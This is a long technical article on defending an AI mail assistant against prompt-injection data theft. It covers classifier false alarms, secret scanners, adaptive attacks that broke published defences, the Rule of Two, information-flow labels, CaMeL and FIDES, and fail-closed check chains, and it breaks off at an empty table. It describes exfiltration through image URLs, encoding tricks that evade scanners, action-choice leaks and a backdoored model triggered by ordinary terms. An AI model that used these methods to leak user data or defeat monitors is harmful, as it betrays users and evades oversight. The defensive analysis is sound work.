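Suppose a mail service screens a million messages a day and ten of them are attacks. Its classifier detects 99% of attacks and raises a false alarm on 0.1% of harmless messages. Each day it will catch 9.9 attacks on average and raise about 1,000 false alarms, so only about one alarm in a hundred will be for a real attack.

Reviewing the alarms at two minutes each would take about 34 hours of work a day. If the application withheld the flagged messages automatically, summaries would omit about 1,000 legitimate messages a day, some of them important. The following table shows results for lower false-alarm rates, with the detection rate kept at 99%.

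| False-alarm rate | False alarms per day | Attacks caught per day | Alarms that are real attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1,000 | 9.9 | 1% |
| 0.01% | 100 | 9.9 | 9% |
| 0.001% | 10 | 9.9 | 50% |

The false-alarm rate has to fall a hundredfold before half the alarms are real. A developer can lower it by raising the threshold, but the classifier would then catch fewer attacks than the table assumes. Adding a second classifier produces more false alarms if the application acts on an alarm from either one, and misses more attacks if the application requires both to agree.

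The 99% figure also depends on which attacks the tester used. If outsiders learned to write emails that got past the classifier nine times in ten, the service would catch one attack a day and still have 1,000 false alarms a day.

### Scanning outgoing text for secrets

An output scanner checks text that is about to leave the application, such as a web address, a tool request or a generated file, and returns a list of suspected secrets. The application can then block the request, mask the secrets or ask the user.

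The mail assistant must scan its output according to where that output is going. When the user asks for the bank's code, the answer has to contain 482913, and a scanner that removed it would break the product. But if the same six digits appear in the address of an image on an outside server, loading the image sends them to that server. The scanner should therefore check every address and tool request, including those inside an answer, but leave the visible text alone unless the answer is going to someone other than the user.

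Pattern-based scanners work well for many API keys, which have a fixed prefix and length. They work badly for login codes, because a pattern that matches six digits in a row also matches order numbers, dates and parts of tracking numbers. Requiring a word such as "code" nearby would remove most of these false alarms, but the scanner could then miss a login code sent out in an attacker's image URL, which need not contain that word.

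Exact matching searches for values that the application already knows to be secret, so it flags far fewer unrelated numbers than a pattern that matches any six-digit number. When a bank sends a user the code 482913, the message's wording makes the code easy to recognise, so the application can add it to a list and remove it when it expires. Suppose a million outgoing addresses a day each contain one unrelated, random six-digit number, and each user has one valid code. The pattern would flag all million addresses, whereas the exact match would flag about one.

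The list of secrets also needs protection. The application can store the HMAC-SHA256 value of each six-digit code instead of the code, and compare the stored values with those computed for every six-digit sequence in the outgoing text. An unkeyed hash would not be enough, because anyone who obtained the list could hash all million possible codes and look for matches.

Exact matching can't find a secret that the application never recorded, such as a code in an unusually worded message or a secret from outside the mailbox. Moia, Sanz and colleagues (2025), in *LLM in the Middle*, point out that a model can memorise personal information and API keys from its training data and reproduce them in an answer. Pattern matching might catch such a key, but exact matching would miss it because the application would have no stored copy.

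A second model can look for private information that has no fixed form, such as a diagnosis or the price in a planned takeover. It receives the outgoing text, its destination and the user's request, and judges whether the task requires sending this information there. It costs more to run than a pattern search and delays each request. It can also raise a false alarm when the user wants to send something private, for example to a doctor. An outsider may also be able to influence its judgement, because the outgoing text can contain words the outsider chose. Nasr and colleagues warn that models used as judges are open to the same kinds of manipulation as the models they judge.

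Re-encoding the code, which can hide it from a user who reads the address, also defeats all three kinds of scanner. A scanner can reverse common encodings before it searches, but an attacker can choose one that it does not reverse. A second model could treat any unreadable string as suspicious, but this would cause many false alarms because many legitimate addresses contain random identifiers. Scanning also doesn't help when the model reveals the code by choosing between harmless addresses.

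Scanning is still useful for accidental leaks, in which nobody tries to hide the data. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports tests in simulated workplaces with ambiguous instructions and complicated permissions. GPT-6 Astra sent data where it should not have gone in 4.3% of the relevant tests, and in 4.5% when it had a policy on when to ask for the user's approval. If no injected instruction caused the leak, an input classifier has nothing to detect, but an output scanner might still recognise a key or a customer's details.

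### Attacks adapted to the defence

Developers commonly test these defences against a fixed set of known attacks. Nasr and colleagues, who include researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, instead tested 12 published defences against attackers who adapted their methods to each one. Ten of the defences dealt with prompt injection, and the other two mainly addressed jailbreaks, in which users themselves try to make a model break its rules.

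In the automated attacks, a program repeatedly proposed attack texts, tried them on the defended system, scored the results and used the best texts to produce the next set. In one version, a language model rewrote the most successful texts. In another, the attacking model's weights changed as it learned what worked. The researchers set no tight limit on computing power because they wanted to know whether each defence could be broken, rather than how much effort it took. They also ran an online competition with more than 500 people.

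For each defence against prompt injection, the table gives the attack success rate, which is the share of attempts that succeeded. The tests used different tasks, so small differences between rows mean little.

| Defence | Method | Success of adapted attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting | Marks text by its source | Above 95% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | Repeats the user's request | Above 95% |
| StruQ | Trains the model | Every case tested |
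| MetaSecAlign | Trains the model | 96% |
| Protect AI Detector, PromptGuard, Model Armor | Classifier | Above 90% |
| PIGuard | Classifier | 71% |
| Data Sentinel | Dummy task | Every case tested |
| MELON | Second run | 76%, or 95% if the attacker knew the design |

Fixed attacks had produced very different results. On a benchmark of agent tasks, they succeeded as little as 1% of the time against spotlighting and prompt sandwiching. MetaSecAlign's developers had reported a 2% attack success rate against it on the same benchmark.

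Sandwiching keeps the model's attention on the user's task, so attackers got past it by presenting the theft as a step that the task required. Many of the texts that passed the classifiers were not obviously harmful, and a classifier strict enough to flag them would also have flagged much more ordinary text. The successful attacks on StruQ mostly imitated the developer's instructions. Attackers who knew MELON's design wrote conditional instructions that took effect only in the normal run.

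On a selected set of defences and tasks, the human participants collectively succeeded in every case, while the automated search succeeded in 69%. A defence counted as broken by humans if anyone in the large group got through, which is a fair standard for a product that anyone can email.

Real products are harder to attack in one respect, because someone who emails a stranger's assistant doesn't see the classifier's score after each attempt, as the automated search did. This gives a private classifier some protection. It gives little to one that anybody can download, because the attacker can test emails on a copy and send only a version that passes. If one email passes a classifier, 10,000 identical copies will normally pass too, so a 99% detection rate does not mean that the classifier would stop 9,900 of them.

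### Results for current models

The models in those experiments are now old, and later ones resist injection much better. OpenAI's automated indirect attacks succeeded 0.21% of the time against GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, compared with 3.77% against its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI has also stopped using two older injection tests because recent models score too well for the results to be informative.

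This kind of training fits Nasr and colleagues' argument that training on a fixed set of attacks fails against new ones, and that only training against attacks developed during training has produced real robustness in the past. Even then, the robustness covered only the kinds of attack used in training. OpenAI used the same GPT-Red approach to train GPT-6 Astra and to run this test, so the 0.21% may be lower than the rate for an unfamiliar attacker.

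The security company Gray Swan, which collects attacks through public competitions, provides an outside comparison. Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026) describe one such competition, and staff of OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and the American and British governments' AI institutes were among its organisers and the paper's co-authors. On 1,810 attacks selected from Gray Swan's 2026 competitions, an attacker with 15 attempts at a scenario had an estimated 8.5% chance of success against GPT-6 Astra with its safeguards on, compared with 27.0% against GPT-5.6 Sol.

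Anthropic's figures are lower still. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that Claude Opus 5, released in July 2026, resisted the attacks in all 129 of Anthropic's browser scenarios. In a Gray Swan test, attackers given 15 attempts succeeded 2.0% of the time, down from 5.5% for Claude Opus 4.8. The attacks and safeguards may have differed from those in OpenAI's test, so the results don't show which company's model is safer. Even with no failures in Anthropic's 129 scenarios, the true failure rate could be as high as about 2.3%.

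Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) describes the model, released in September, as more resistant to injection than Opus 5. The model's *System Card* (2026) reports that it did about as well as Opus 5 or better on every injection test, but is more likely than earlier models to follow some malicious instructions.

These are large improvements, but the Gray Swan attacks used on GPT-6 Astra came from competitions held before its release, and nobody had adapted them to its weaknesses. By the standard Nasr and colleagues propose, a low score on such a collection is necessary but not sufficient to show that a determined attacker would fail.

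Older results show that persistence can greatly increase an attacker's chance of success. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports that the model failed 4.7% of the time against one strong attack, 33.6% against ten and 63% against a hundred. If every attempt had had the same independent 4.7% chance, a hundred attempts would have succeeded 99% of the time. The lower observed rate of 63% suggests that the model resisted almost every attack in some scenarios but failed quickly in others. An average over scenarios can therefore hide the weak ones that an attacker would choose.

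### Whether detection can be a security boundary

Willison is deeply suspicious of products that claim to catch 95% of attacks, because in web security 95% is a failing grade. There are endless ways to phrase an instruction, and an attacker can keep trying until one works. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre has similarly warned that developers may never fully solve the problem inside the model, according to a summary on Superalign, a personal blog.

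VentureBeat reports that attacks on a browser agent running Claude Opus 4.8 succeeded in 31.5% of attempts without Anthropic's additional safeguards and in 0.5% with them. OpenAI says that most of the attacks it knows of against ChatGPT fail because the model's safety training makes it refuse. Nasr and colleagues consider detectors useful because they are easy to add and stop some unsophisticated attacks.

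The safeguards had much less effect on a persistent attacker in an earlier test, in which Claude Opus 4.6 operated a computer through its graphical interface. VentureBeat reports that by the 200th attempt, attacks had succeeded in 78.6% of cases without safeguards and 57.1% with them. The two results aren't directly comparable because the models and settings differed, but they are consistent with the view that a filter can stop most individual attempts and still fail against an attacker who keeps trying.

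The two sides disagree less than they appear to. OpenAI itself argues that filtering input is not enough and that the surrounding system must limit the damage when an attack succeeds. Willison's objection applies most strongly to developers who leave an outward channel open because a classifier scores well. For the mail assistant, an injection-resistant model and an inexpensive classifier are both worth having, but neither justifies letting the page load images from any server.

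What the application does after an alarm also affects how useful the classifier is. If it deletes the suspicious email, each false alarm may make the user miss an important message. It could instead summarise the email as usual but turn off outside images, links and the fetch tool for the rest of that conversation. A false alarm would then only inconvenience the user, so the developer could choose a lower threshold and catch more attacks. The application could also apply these restrictions whenever a conversation includes mail from an outsider, whatever the classifier's score.

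## Tracking which data may leave after untrusted text is read

Turning off images, links and the fetch tool whenever a conversation includes an outsider's mail is a simple version of a broader defence, which is to assume that the model will follow the injected instructions and to limit what it can reach or send afterwards. Microsoft's *Information-flow control* gives developers the rule of thumb that anything an agent can do for its user, it can also do by mistake or for an attacker.

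### Least privilege and the Rule of Two

Least privilege means giving a program only the access its current task requires. To summarise the morning's mail, the mail assistant must read today's messages, but it doesn't need to open old files, send mail or run code. The application can give it read-only access to the mailbox for that request and leave out the other tools. The mail server or the application has to enforce these permissions, because a model that obeys an injected email may also ignore an instruction to stay out of the files. In its guidance for businesses, OpenAI likewise asks for authorisation controls that still work when an agent is mistaken or misaligned.

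Least privilege does not protect the login code here, because the assistant needs the bank's message to write the summary. Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) therefore limits combinations of permissions. Within one session, an agent that works without supervision may have at most two of these properties:

- A: it processes untrustworthy input
- B: it can access private data or sensitive systems
- C: it can change something or communicate externally

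The rule draws on Willison's three conditions for data theft, but property C also covers actions such as deleting a file, which do harm without sending anything out. Meta applies the rule to an email agent much like the mail assistant:

| Properties kept | How the agent changes | What the user loses |
|---|---|---|
| B and C | It reads mail only from trusted senders | Summaries of mail from strangers |
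| A and C | It has no private data, for example because it runs in a test environment | Any help with the real mailbox |
| A and B | It writes only to trusted recipients, or after a person has checked the draft | Time spent approving messages |

Only the last option suits an assistant that summarises all of a user's mail. Relying on trusted senders also gives less protection than it appears to, because a colleague can forward an outsider's message without noticing the instructions in it.

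Removing property C completely is difficult. Meta's example travel assistant keeps A and B but limits C by asking the user to confirm bookings and by opening only web addresses returned by trusted sources. An outsider who controls several of those addresses could still learn a few bits from each page the assistant opens.

Meta also allows an agent to switch from one pair of properties to another during a session. For example, it could browse the web without private data, then lose its outside connections before opening internal systems. That loss must be permanent because any injected text from the web stays in the model's context. If a task needs all three properties at once, Meta requires human approval or another reliable check, but warns that people may approve requests blindly. It presents the rule as a supplement to least privilege.

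### Lockdown Mode

ChatGPT has an optional setting, Lockdown Mode, that blocks most outward communication. OpenAI's *Introducing Lockdown Mode and Elevated Risk labels in ChatGPT* (2026) announced it for business and institutional plans in February, and an update in June extended it to personal accounts. When the setting is on, ChatGPT browses only cached pages, so outside servers receive no live requests. The setting also disables Deep Research (the tool that Radware's ShadowLeak attack used), Agent Mode, file downloads, images from the web, and network access for code in the Canvas editor.

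OpenAI's help page *Lockdown Mode* lists several gaps in the setting. It doesn't restrict Codex's network access. In organisation-managed workspaces, it doesn't automatically disable connected apps, so administrators must choose which apps and actions to permit. OpenAI advises them to consider who could see the result of each action. Reading from a trusted app is less risky than writing to it, and OpenAI recommends against write actions if an attacker might see their effects. Users with personal accounts can turn the setting off for one chat, which gives an attacker a reason to make the model claim that a task requires turning it off.

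OpenAI says most users don't need Lockdown Mode, and it has a considerable drawback. It blocks a request for today's train times as well as one that contains a login code, because the restriction applies whatever data the conversation contains. A more selective restriction requires tracking where the data in each request came from.

### Labels for secrecy and trust

Information-flow control attaches labels to data and checks them before the data leaves. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes a version for agents in which each input has two labels. The secrecy label lists the people who may read the data, and the trust label records whether an outsider could have written or altered it.

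When the application combines several inputs, it computes the new labels as follows:

```
readers of the mixture = people who may read every input
mixture is trusted     = only if every input is trusted
```

The model's output receives the labels of everything in the prompt, because no one can reliably tell which inputs influenced the output. This is cautious, since a sentence in the summary may depend on only one message.

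In the mail assistant, the user's request has no secrecy restriction. The application trusts the bank's message because the mail server has authenticated the sender. It does not trust the outsider's email. The labels change as each item enters the conversation:

| Item | Who may read it | Trusted? | Conversation afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| The user's request | Anyone | Yes | Anyone may read it, trusted |
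| The bank's message with 482913 | User and bank | Yes | User and bank may read it, trusted |
| The outsider's email | User and outsider | No | Only the user may read it, untrusted |

Suppose the model now follows the injected instructions and writes the address of an image on the outsider's server. Before the page loads the image, the application compares the people who could receive the request with the people who may read the conversation. Anyone might run an unknown server, so the application refuses. It would refuse whether the address contained 482913, an encoded version that a scanner would miss or nothing secret at all, because encoding the code doesn't change its label.

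The application makes the same comparison at every exit:

| Exit | Who could receive the data | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Text on the user's own page | The user | Allow |
| Image or link on an unknown server | Anyone | Refuse |
| Post in a shared Slack channel | The channel's members | Ask the user |
| Reply to the outsider | The outsider | Ask the user |

The secrecy check does not stop an injection from causing other harm, such as deleting mail. For actions with serious consequences, Costa and colleagues also require the request to come from a trusted context.

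Microsoft shows that labels can also prevent accidental leaks. In its example, an assistant replies to a user's unanswered mail. One message, from Priya, previews the quarterly sales, and another comes from Marco, who is not supposed to know the figures yet. Once the assistant has read both, only the user may read its drafts, so it can't send Marco a reply without approval. If Priya had copied Marco into her message, the assistant could have replied to him without approval.

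This tracking works only if the developer correctly lists who can receive data at each exit. If a developer marked Bing's image search as an internal Microsoft service, data sent there would be labelled as going to a safe place, and the relay attacks on Copilot would get through. A saved file needs the same care if another program will later load the links inside it.

### CaMeL: planning before reading any mail

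Under the rules so far, reading one untrusted email restricts the rest of the conversation. Google DeepMind's CaMeL (2025) reduces this problem by keeping untrusted text away from the model that plans actions. It builds on Willison's proposal to use one model to plan and another to process untrusted text.

Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLoT*, describe CaMeL's parts. The planning model sees the user's request and writes a program in a restricted form of Python. For the morning summary, a simplified program would be:

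```python
messages = read_mail(date="today")
summary = quarantined_model("Summarise these messages", messages)
show(summary)
```

An interpreter runs the program and makes the tool calls. The quarantined model reads the emails, but it has no tools, and the planner never receives its answers. The outsider's email can therefore spoil the summary, but it can't add a web page request to the program.

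The last line can still leak the code. The quarantined model has read both the bank's message and the outsider's email, so it can put an image address containing 482913 into the summary. Displaying the summary would then send the code out, even if the program followed its plan exactly. CaMeL's interpreter records the source and permitted readers of every value, so its records show that the summary is private. The developer must use those records in a policy for `show`, such as one that displays the words but removes all outside images and links.

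Policies are also necessary because an attacker can change the data a correct plan uses. If the user asks the assistant to send an invoice to the address in Anna's latest message, an attack might make the quarantined model extract a different address, and the program would then send the invoice to the wrong person. *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents* (2026) tested attacks of this kind, which succeeded 49.1% of the time against an undefended agent and 25.0% of the time against CaMeL without policies. A policy could stop the program from sending the invoice if the address came from an untrusted source or the recipient had no right to read it.

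### FIDES: hiding text only when necessary

CaMeL's planner must anticipate every step before it sees any results. FIDES, which Costa and colleagues built at Microsoft, lets the model choose each step as it goes. When a tool returns data that would make the conversation less trusted or more secret, FIDES stores the data and shows the model only a variable name, such as `email_3.body`.

The model can pass this variable to another tool without reading it. It can also query an isolated model about the contents, or open the variable, in which case the variable's labels apply to the rest of the conversation. Suppose the user asks the assistant to schedule any meeting requested in the morning's mail. The isolated model can return yes or no to indicate whether the mail contains a request. The main model then plans the calendar entry, and the isolated model extracts the date and time into another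 variable.

FIDES can treat a yes-or-no answer more leniently than free text because the answer contains at most one bit and can't carry an instruction. A six-digit number is also hard to hide an instruction in, but it can reveal an entire login code. A policy that treats short answers as trusted should therefore still check who may read them.

### Security and cost on AgentDojo

Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo, a benchmark of 97 simulated tasks in which some of the data contains injections. There were 152 successful attacks on an ordinary agent without policies, but none on either that agent or FIDES with policies. The benchmark's automatic scoring counted three successes against FIDES, but the researchers examined them and found no real violations.

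The policies stopped the attacks, and FIDES's variables let agents complete some tasks that the policies would otherwise have blocked. The table gives the share of tasks each agent completed with GPT-4o when there was no attack. The last row weights each group by its number of tasks.

| Tasks | Ordinary agent, no policies | Ordinary agent with policies | FIDES with policies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office work, including mail | 75.0% | 37.0% | 59.0% |
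| Travel | 70.0% | 73.0% | 41.0% |
| Banking | 98.8% | 37.5% | 52.5% |
| Slack | 93.3% | 20.0% | 47.6% |
| All 97 tasks | 82% | 41% | 52% |

Much of the loss comes from tasks that the policies are meant to block. Many banking tasks ask the agent to read a file and follow what it says, which is also how an injection works. Only 5% of the office tasks require the agent to choose its actions based on what it reads, compared with about 43% of the banking and Slack tasks, so a mail assistant is a relatively favourable case. A better model also helps, and with OpenAI's o1, FIDES's average lead over the ordinary agent with policies grew from 8 to 16 percentage points.

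The perfect security result came under favourable conditions, because the researchers labelled a data field as untrusted if at least one of AgentDojo's attacks used it. A developer doesn't know in advance which fields attacks will use, and might trust one that an attacker can write to, such as the location in a calendar invitation.

CaMeL shows a similar trade-off. *SecureClaw* (2026), which presents a rival defence, reports that none of 629 AgentDojo attacks succeeded against CaMeL, but that CaMeL completed only 29 of the 97 tasks when there was no attack. SecureClaw let four attacks through and completed 59 tasks. Part of the gap in completed tasks may depend on how exactly the tools' outputs were described beforehand, because CaMeL's planner has to write code that handles a tool's output before seeing any.

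Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026), in *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, added such descriptions before testing newer models. On a separate benchmark of professional tasks, CaMeL reduced the share completed by 21.6 percentage points on average, but by only 13.4 points for the two strongest models, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5. More capable planners thus reduce the loss in task completion but don't eliminate it.

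CaMeL also holds up better than classifiers against attackers who adapt, because rewording an injection does little to defeat a system that tracks where data came from, provided its policies are correct. In *AutoDojo*, Ma, Li and colleagues (2026) gave a language model six rounds to rewrite each injection, telling it only which attempts had succeeded. On GPT-4o-mini protected by the PIGuard classifier, this raised the attack success rate from zero to 28.0%. CaMeL was the most effective of the ten defences overall, but it reduced the number of completed tasks the most on four of the five models.

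Checking a label takes little computation, but isolating untrusted text adds model calls. *ToolFence* (2026) reports that CaMeL was significantly slower than lightweight filters because it must write a program, often repair it after errors, and call the quarantined model for each piece of untrusted text. FIDES also makes a second model call whenever the agent needs to process hidden text, which happens nearly every time it summarizes mail from strangers.

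### Successors and early deployments

CaMeL normally checks a policy when the program reaches the relevant tool, so a long task may fail at its last step. CaMeLoT checks some policies before any tool runs. It converts the program into a model of all its possible paths and searches for one that violates a policy, such as sending a message to an untrusted recipient. If it finds one, it describes the path to the planner, which tries to repair the program. Policies that depend on actual values, such as who may read a particular email, still need a check at run time.

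*CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) adapts the design to agents that operate a computer through its screen. The planner writes all the steps and branches in advance, and a separate model examines the screenshots.

In systems with several agents, labels can also disappear when one agent passes text to another. Peters-Gill and colleagues showed this with three agents that each ran CaMeL. The coordinating agent put a summary of untrusted data into its request to a messaging agent, which treated the whole request as a trusted instruction and sent the data to an attacker. Their extension, multi-CaMeL, sends instructions and data separately and keeps the labels attached to the data. On a version of AgentDojo with several agents, the average attack success rate fell from 12.9% without CaMeL to 0.2% with CaMeL in each agent, and to zero with multi-CaMeL. The benefit depended on the model, because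 without CaMeL 36.1% of attacks in the test succeeded against GPT-4.1 and none succeeded against GPT-5.5.

Microsoft has begun to add labels to its developer tools. Microsoft's *Stop prompt injection from hijacking your agent* (2026) announced an experimental version of FIDES in May for its Agent Framework for building agents. GitHub's command-line version of Copilot also has experimental support, and GitHub's server for connecting agents to code repositories can attach labels to what it returns. The server marks content from public repositories as public and untrusted, and content from private repositories as private and trusted. Trusting everything in a private repository is convenient but not always safe, because an employee may copy an outsider's bug report into it.

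The Agent Framework has a riskier default, which treats data from a tool as trusted and public if the developer forgot to label it. In the mail assistant, a new, unlabelled tool that reads attachments could bring in hostile instructions or private data without changing the conversation's labels. Microsoft is considering stricter defaults. Until it adopts them, developers should refuse to run any tool that has no labels.

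### Labels that spread and users who override them

Labels only become more restrictive as data accumulates, a problem known as label creep. After reading one outsider's email and one private message, the mail assistant can send almost nothing outside for the rest of the conversation. In the Agent Framework, one untrusted item likewise makes the rest of the run untrusted unless the developer explicitly removes that item.

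Splitting the work among several agents can slow the spread of secret labels. Gregory, Domico and colleagues (2026), in *The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, simulated tasks of 20 tool calls and measured how many calls ended up labelled secret. Labels spread further when data passed through a central coordinator, a common design, than when agents sent it directly to those that needed it. With five agents and four secret tool calls, the difference was about five percentage points.

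Adding agents also helped, but the number of connections to monitor could grow with the square of the number of agents. Giving the tools that handle secrets to a few dedicated agents reduced the spread in every layout. The mail assistant could do this by having one agent handle login codes and another, which never receives them, summarise the rest of the mail. Even the best layout did not stop the spread completely. The simulation contained no language model and counted every call with a secret label as a loss, although many such calls, like showing a code to its owner, would be harmless.

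Someone must be able to relax the labels when they block a legitimate action. For example, a user might ask the assistant to send a landlord the moving date from a removal company's email. The secrecy check would block this sensible reply because the landlord was not a recipient of that email. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) describes two established kinds of exception. Declassification permits the release of particular secret information, and endorsement lets the system treat particular untrusted data as trusted for a defined purpose.

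An exception should be as small as the task allows. For example, the application could show the user a date and its recipient, the landlord, and ask for approval to send it once. If the user instead approved all mail from the removal company as trusted, a later injection from that address could affect every conversation. Microsoft's sample policy for posting messages requires approval only when someone in the channel lacks permission to read the content, and the request lists those people. This means fewer dialogs, but the user can still approve a harmful message.

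Yocam, Vaidyan and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic AI Defense*, tested a way to mark selected data as trusted and record each decision. It raised the completion of legitimate tasks from 67% to 100% without letting any of their attacks through. The test included only 24 attack payloads, so it gives little evidence of how people would use such a method over months of ordinary work.

*Confuse the Model, Control the Flow* (2026) uses a content checker to make the decision instead. Unlike an ordinary output scanner, the checker receives the outgoing text together with every record that might have contributed to it, so it can look for paraphrased or coded private data. But if the checker is allowed to release data, the guarantee again depends on the checker deciding correctly.

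### Leaks through the choice of action

Labels follow data that moves from an input into a request. They are less reliable when a secret only determines which action takes place. For example, a program might reply "Thanks" to an outsider if the first digit of a login code is even, and send nothing if it is odd. The reply contains no private data, but whether it arrives reveals one bit of information about the code.

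Costa and colleagues acknowledge that FIDES does not prevent this kind of leak. Preventing it fully would mean forbidding nearly every action an outsider could see once the agent had read anything secret. CaMeL can leak data in the same way if a plan contains branches that depend on private data. An email can't add a branch to the plan, but it may influence which branch the program takes.

*Ghost in the Agent* (2026) tested FIDES on a benchmark created for a competing tracker. FIDES missed 23 of 40 cases in which data influenced an action indirectly. It also raised false alarms in 94 of 140 cases in which the untrusted data had not affected the action. A stricter policy would catch more of the indirect influence but would also block even more actions that the untrusted data had not affected.

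A practical compromise for the mail assistant is to limit its visible actions after it reads a login code. It could send no automatic replies in that conversation and make no outside requests until the code expires.

### When the model itself is compromised

Zhang and Pei (2026), in *Your LLM Agent Can Leak Your Data*, consider an attacker who supplies the model rather than hostile text. The attacker fine-tunes an open model to steal data when a question contains certain ordinary terms from a field such as medicine or live streaming, then publishes it as a specialist assistant. The model behaves normally until a user asks such a question, then reads the user's stored details and sends them to the attacker's server in what looks like a routine search for information. The server can return text that steers the conversation towards details the attacker doesn't yet have.

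An injection classifier would detect nothing in the user's question, and training the original model to resist injections would not help, because the attacker has changed its weights. The Rule of Two might not stop the theft either. It permits an agent that reads only the user's own data and contacts outside services, because that agent has just two of the three properties, but here the danger comes from the model itself.

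Some label policies would fail for the same reason. FIDES assumes that the model is trustworthy, and Microsoft's sample policy skips the check on who may read the data if the whole context is trusted. The user's question and stored details would both count as trusted, so the policy would let the model send them out. The check should therefore apply in every context, except for releases that the user has approved through the application. Under that rule, even if a compromised CaMeL planner wrote the theft into its program, the interpreter's check on who could receive the data would stop it.

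Controls on destinations work even if the model's output is false. Zhang and Pei note that services with strict lists of permitted connections are less exposed than the self-hosted agents they studied, which could often contact any server. Label records must also be independent of the model. In Yocam and colleagues' design, the layer that carries out tool calls keeps its own record of where data came from and ignores any history the agent supplies. If a compromised mail assistant then falsely identified 482913 as an order number from a public web page, the application would still have a record of the bank's message entering the conversation.

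## Combining the controls into one chain

Labels, address checks and network rules protect the mail assistant only if every outgoing request passes through them in a workable order. The application must also refuse a request when one of the checks crashes. Even then, adding controls helps less than it appears to if the same attack can bypass several of them.

### The order of the checks

The chain begins when the user asks for a summary and ends with a logged network connection. The model runs between stages 3 and 4.

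| Stage | What it receives | What it decides | If it crashes or times out |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Permissions | The user's request | Which data and tools the task needs | Provide no tools |
| 2. Labels | Each message and the mail server's record of its sender | Who may read it and whether to trust it | Treat it as untrusted and readable only by the user |
| 3. Injection classifier | Untrusted text | Whether to restrict outside requests in this conversation | Restrict them |
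| 4. Parser and sanitiser | The model's answer or tool request | Which elements or requests have a permitted form | Show plain text and run no tool |
| 5. Label check | The request, its labels and everyone who could receive it | Allow, refuse or ask | Refuse |
| 6. Secret scanner | The complete address, file or message | Whether it contains a known secret | Refuse |
| 7. URL provenance check | The exact web address | Fetch, refuse or ask | Refuse |
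| 8. User approval | The destination and the data, described by the application | Whether to send this request once | Treat silence as a refusal |
| 9. Log | The request and all decisions so far | Whether a complete record exists | Refuse |
| 10. Network rule | The final connection | Whether the host is permitted | Open no connection, and serve no page without its CSP |

Images and links in the answer count as requests too.

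The application attaches labels before any model reads the text. Stages 5 to 7 have to examine the address in its final form. If later code decodes the address or adds a parameter, the application will send an address it hasn't checked, so a rewritten request must go back to stage 4. Approval comes after the automatic checks so that the user sees only the requests those checks can't settle. The application writes the log entry before it opens the connection, so a crash during the request still leaves a record.

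One control can damage information that another needs. *DefenseComposer* (2026) examined a stack of four defences, which failed 38 times on harmless tasks. In 30 of those failures, the blocks had compounded or an earlier defence had caused a later refusal or rewrite. One defence could corrupt file identifiers, and another could remove the boundary markers that a third had added. The mail assistant should therefore keep the user's original request and the labels in separate records, where a control that alters the prompt can't change them.

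Stages 5 to 8 also depend on stage 4, because they can stop an image only if stage 4 has recognised it as one. If the parser misses an unusual notation that the browser will display, the browser's CSP is the only remaining obstacle. Tool requests don't have this weakness, because the application can run a request only after parsing it.

### Refusing when a check fails

A check fails closed if a crash or timeout stops the request, and fails open if the request goes ahead. Microsoft's Copilot Studio, a product for building agents, lets an organisation connect an outside detector that reviews each tool call before the agent makes it. This optional check fails open by default. If the detector doesn't respond within one second, the agent "assumes approval and continues", according to Microsoft. In its preview documentation, Microsoft says administrators can choose "Block the query" instead.

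The default keeps agents working when the detector's provider has an outage, but it also means the detector protects private data only while it responds quickly. Copilot Studio sends the detector the recent conversation and the output of earlier tools, so an outsider might be able to slow it down with a very long email.

Failing closed makes an application less reliable. If a request needs five checks and each works 99.9% of the time, independent outages would block about one request in 200. The application can limit the disruption by offering a safe alternative when a check is unavailable. *AuthGuard-R* (2026), a design for robots controlled by language models, rejects ordinary actions when its checker fails but keeps a few emergency actions available, such as stopping. Similarly, the mail assistant could provide a plain-text summary without links, images or tools.

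An outsider could also crash the parser on purpose with a malformed message. The application should process each message separately, so the user loses only that message from the summary.

This simplified function implements the refusal but omits the user's approval. `check` runs stages 5 to 7 and raises an error if it takes longer than a second.

```python
def send(request, context):
    try:
        decision = check(request, context, timeout=1)
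        log(request, decision)
    except Exception:
        return REFUSED
    if decision != "allow":
        return REFUSED
    return proxy.fetch(request)
```

The fetch starts only after the check approves it. Starting both together would save time, but cancelling the fetch if the check rejects it may not work. *Stop Means Stop* (2026) tested several frameworks for building agents and found tool actions that took effect after the framework had reported a cancellation or timeout.

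### Why miss rates do not simply multiply

Suppose the model obeys an injected email 5% of the time, the sanitiser misses 10% of dangerous images, and the network rule misses 5% of forbidden requests. If these failures are independent, the chance that one email steals the code is

0.05 × 0.10 × 0.05 = 0.00025, or 1 in 4,000.

*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) gives the same formula for any number of layers and says that "everyone recommends layers and nobody says what a layer is worth".

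The calculation treats attacks as random, but attackers choose them. The 10% that the sanitiser misses may all be reference-style images, and the 5% that the network rule misses may all go through one relay. An attacker who knows both gaps can use them every time, as Aim Labs did in EchoLeak. The correct calculation uses the chance that each layer misses the chosen attack, given that the earlier layers missed it.

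| What the attacker can repeat | Calculation | Chance per email |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.05 × 0.10 × 0.05 | 1 in 4,000 |
| A notation that the sanitiser misses | 0.05 × 1 × 0.05 | 1 in 400 |
| A relay that the network rule permits | 0.05 × 0.10 × 1 | 1 in 200 |
| Both | 0.05 × 1 × 1 | 1 in 20 |

With both bypasses, the chance that at least one of twenty emails succeeds is 64%, assuming each has an independent 5% chance. The developer would have expected 0.5% from the first row.

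Controls can fail on the same cases even when nobody adapts the attack. Yang (2026), in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, compared several checks on 1,119 proposed agent actions, 560 of which should be blocked. One check was a set of 174 text patterns, and the others were language models acting as judges. In the table, an action referred to a human counts as caught.

| Pair of checks | Missed by each alone | Both miss, if independent | Both miss, as measured |
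|---|---|---|---|
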